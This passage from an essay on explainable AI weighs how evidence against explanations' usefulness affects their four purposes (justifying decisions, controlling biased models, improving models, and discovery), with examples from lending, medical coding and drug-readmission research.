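The objection affects the four purposes of explanation differently.

| Purpose | What the objection weakens | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Justify | Reasons as a guide to when a professional should trust an output | Reasons and data that an affected person can contest; evidence that supports the decision by itself |
| Control | Relying on users to notice a biased model | Searches for faults by developers and validators |
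| Improve | Very little | Finding out why a model failed a test |
| Discover | Treating an explanation as a finding | Ideas for researchers to test |

This evidence most weakens the case for using explanations to justify decisions, which was also the most common motive among the NLP practitioners interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues. A list of influential words may satisfy a loan officer without helping her decide. The law can still require the lender to give reasons to an applicant she refuses, whether or not those reasons improve her decisions, and a quoted sentence can still justify a medical code to an auditor.

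These experiments mostly concern people making one decision after another, so they provide little evidence about whether explanations help with control and improvement. In that work, developers and validators can look at thousands of outputs, take their time and test what they suspect. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to test explanations on specific tasks such as debugging and auditing. Until more of them do, the case for these two purposes rests largely on examples like the horse pictures and on practitioners' reports that explanations helped.

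Researchers still have to test any possible discovery that comes from a model's explanations. If the explanations suggest that a drug raises the risk of readmission, for example, researchers have to study both patients who take it and patients who do not.
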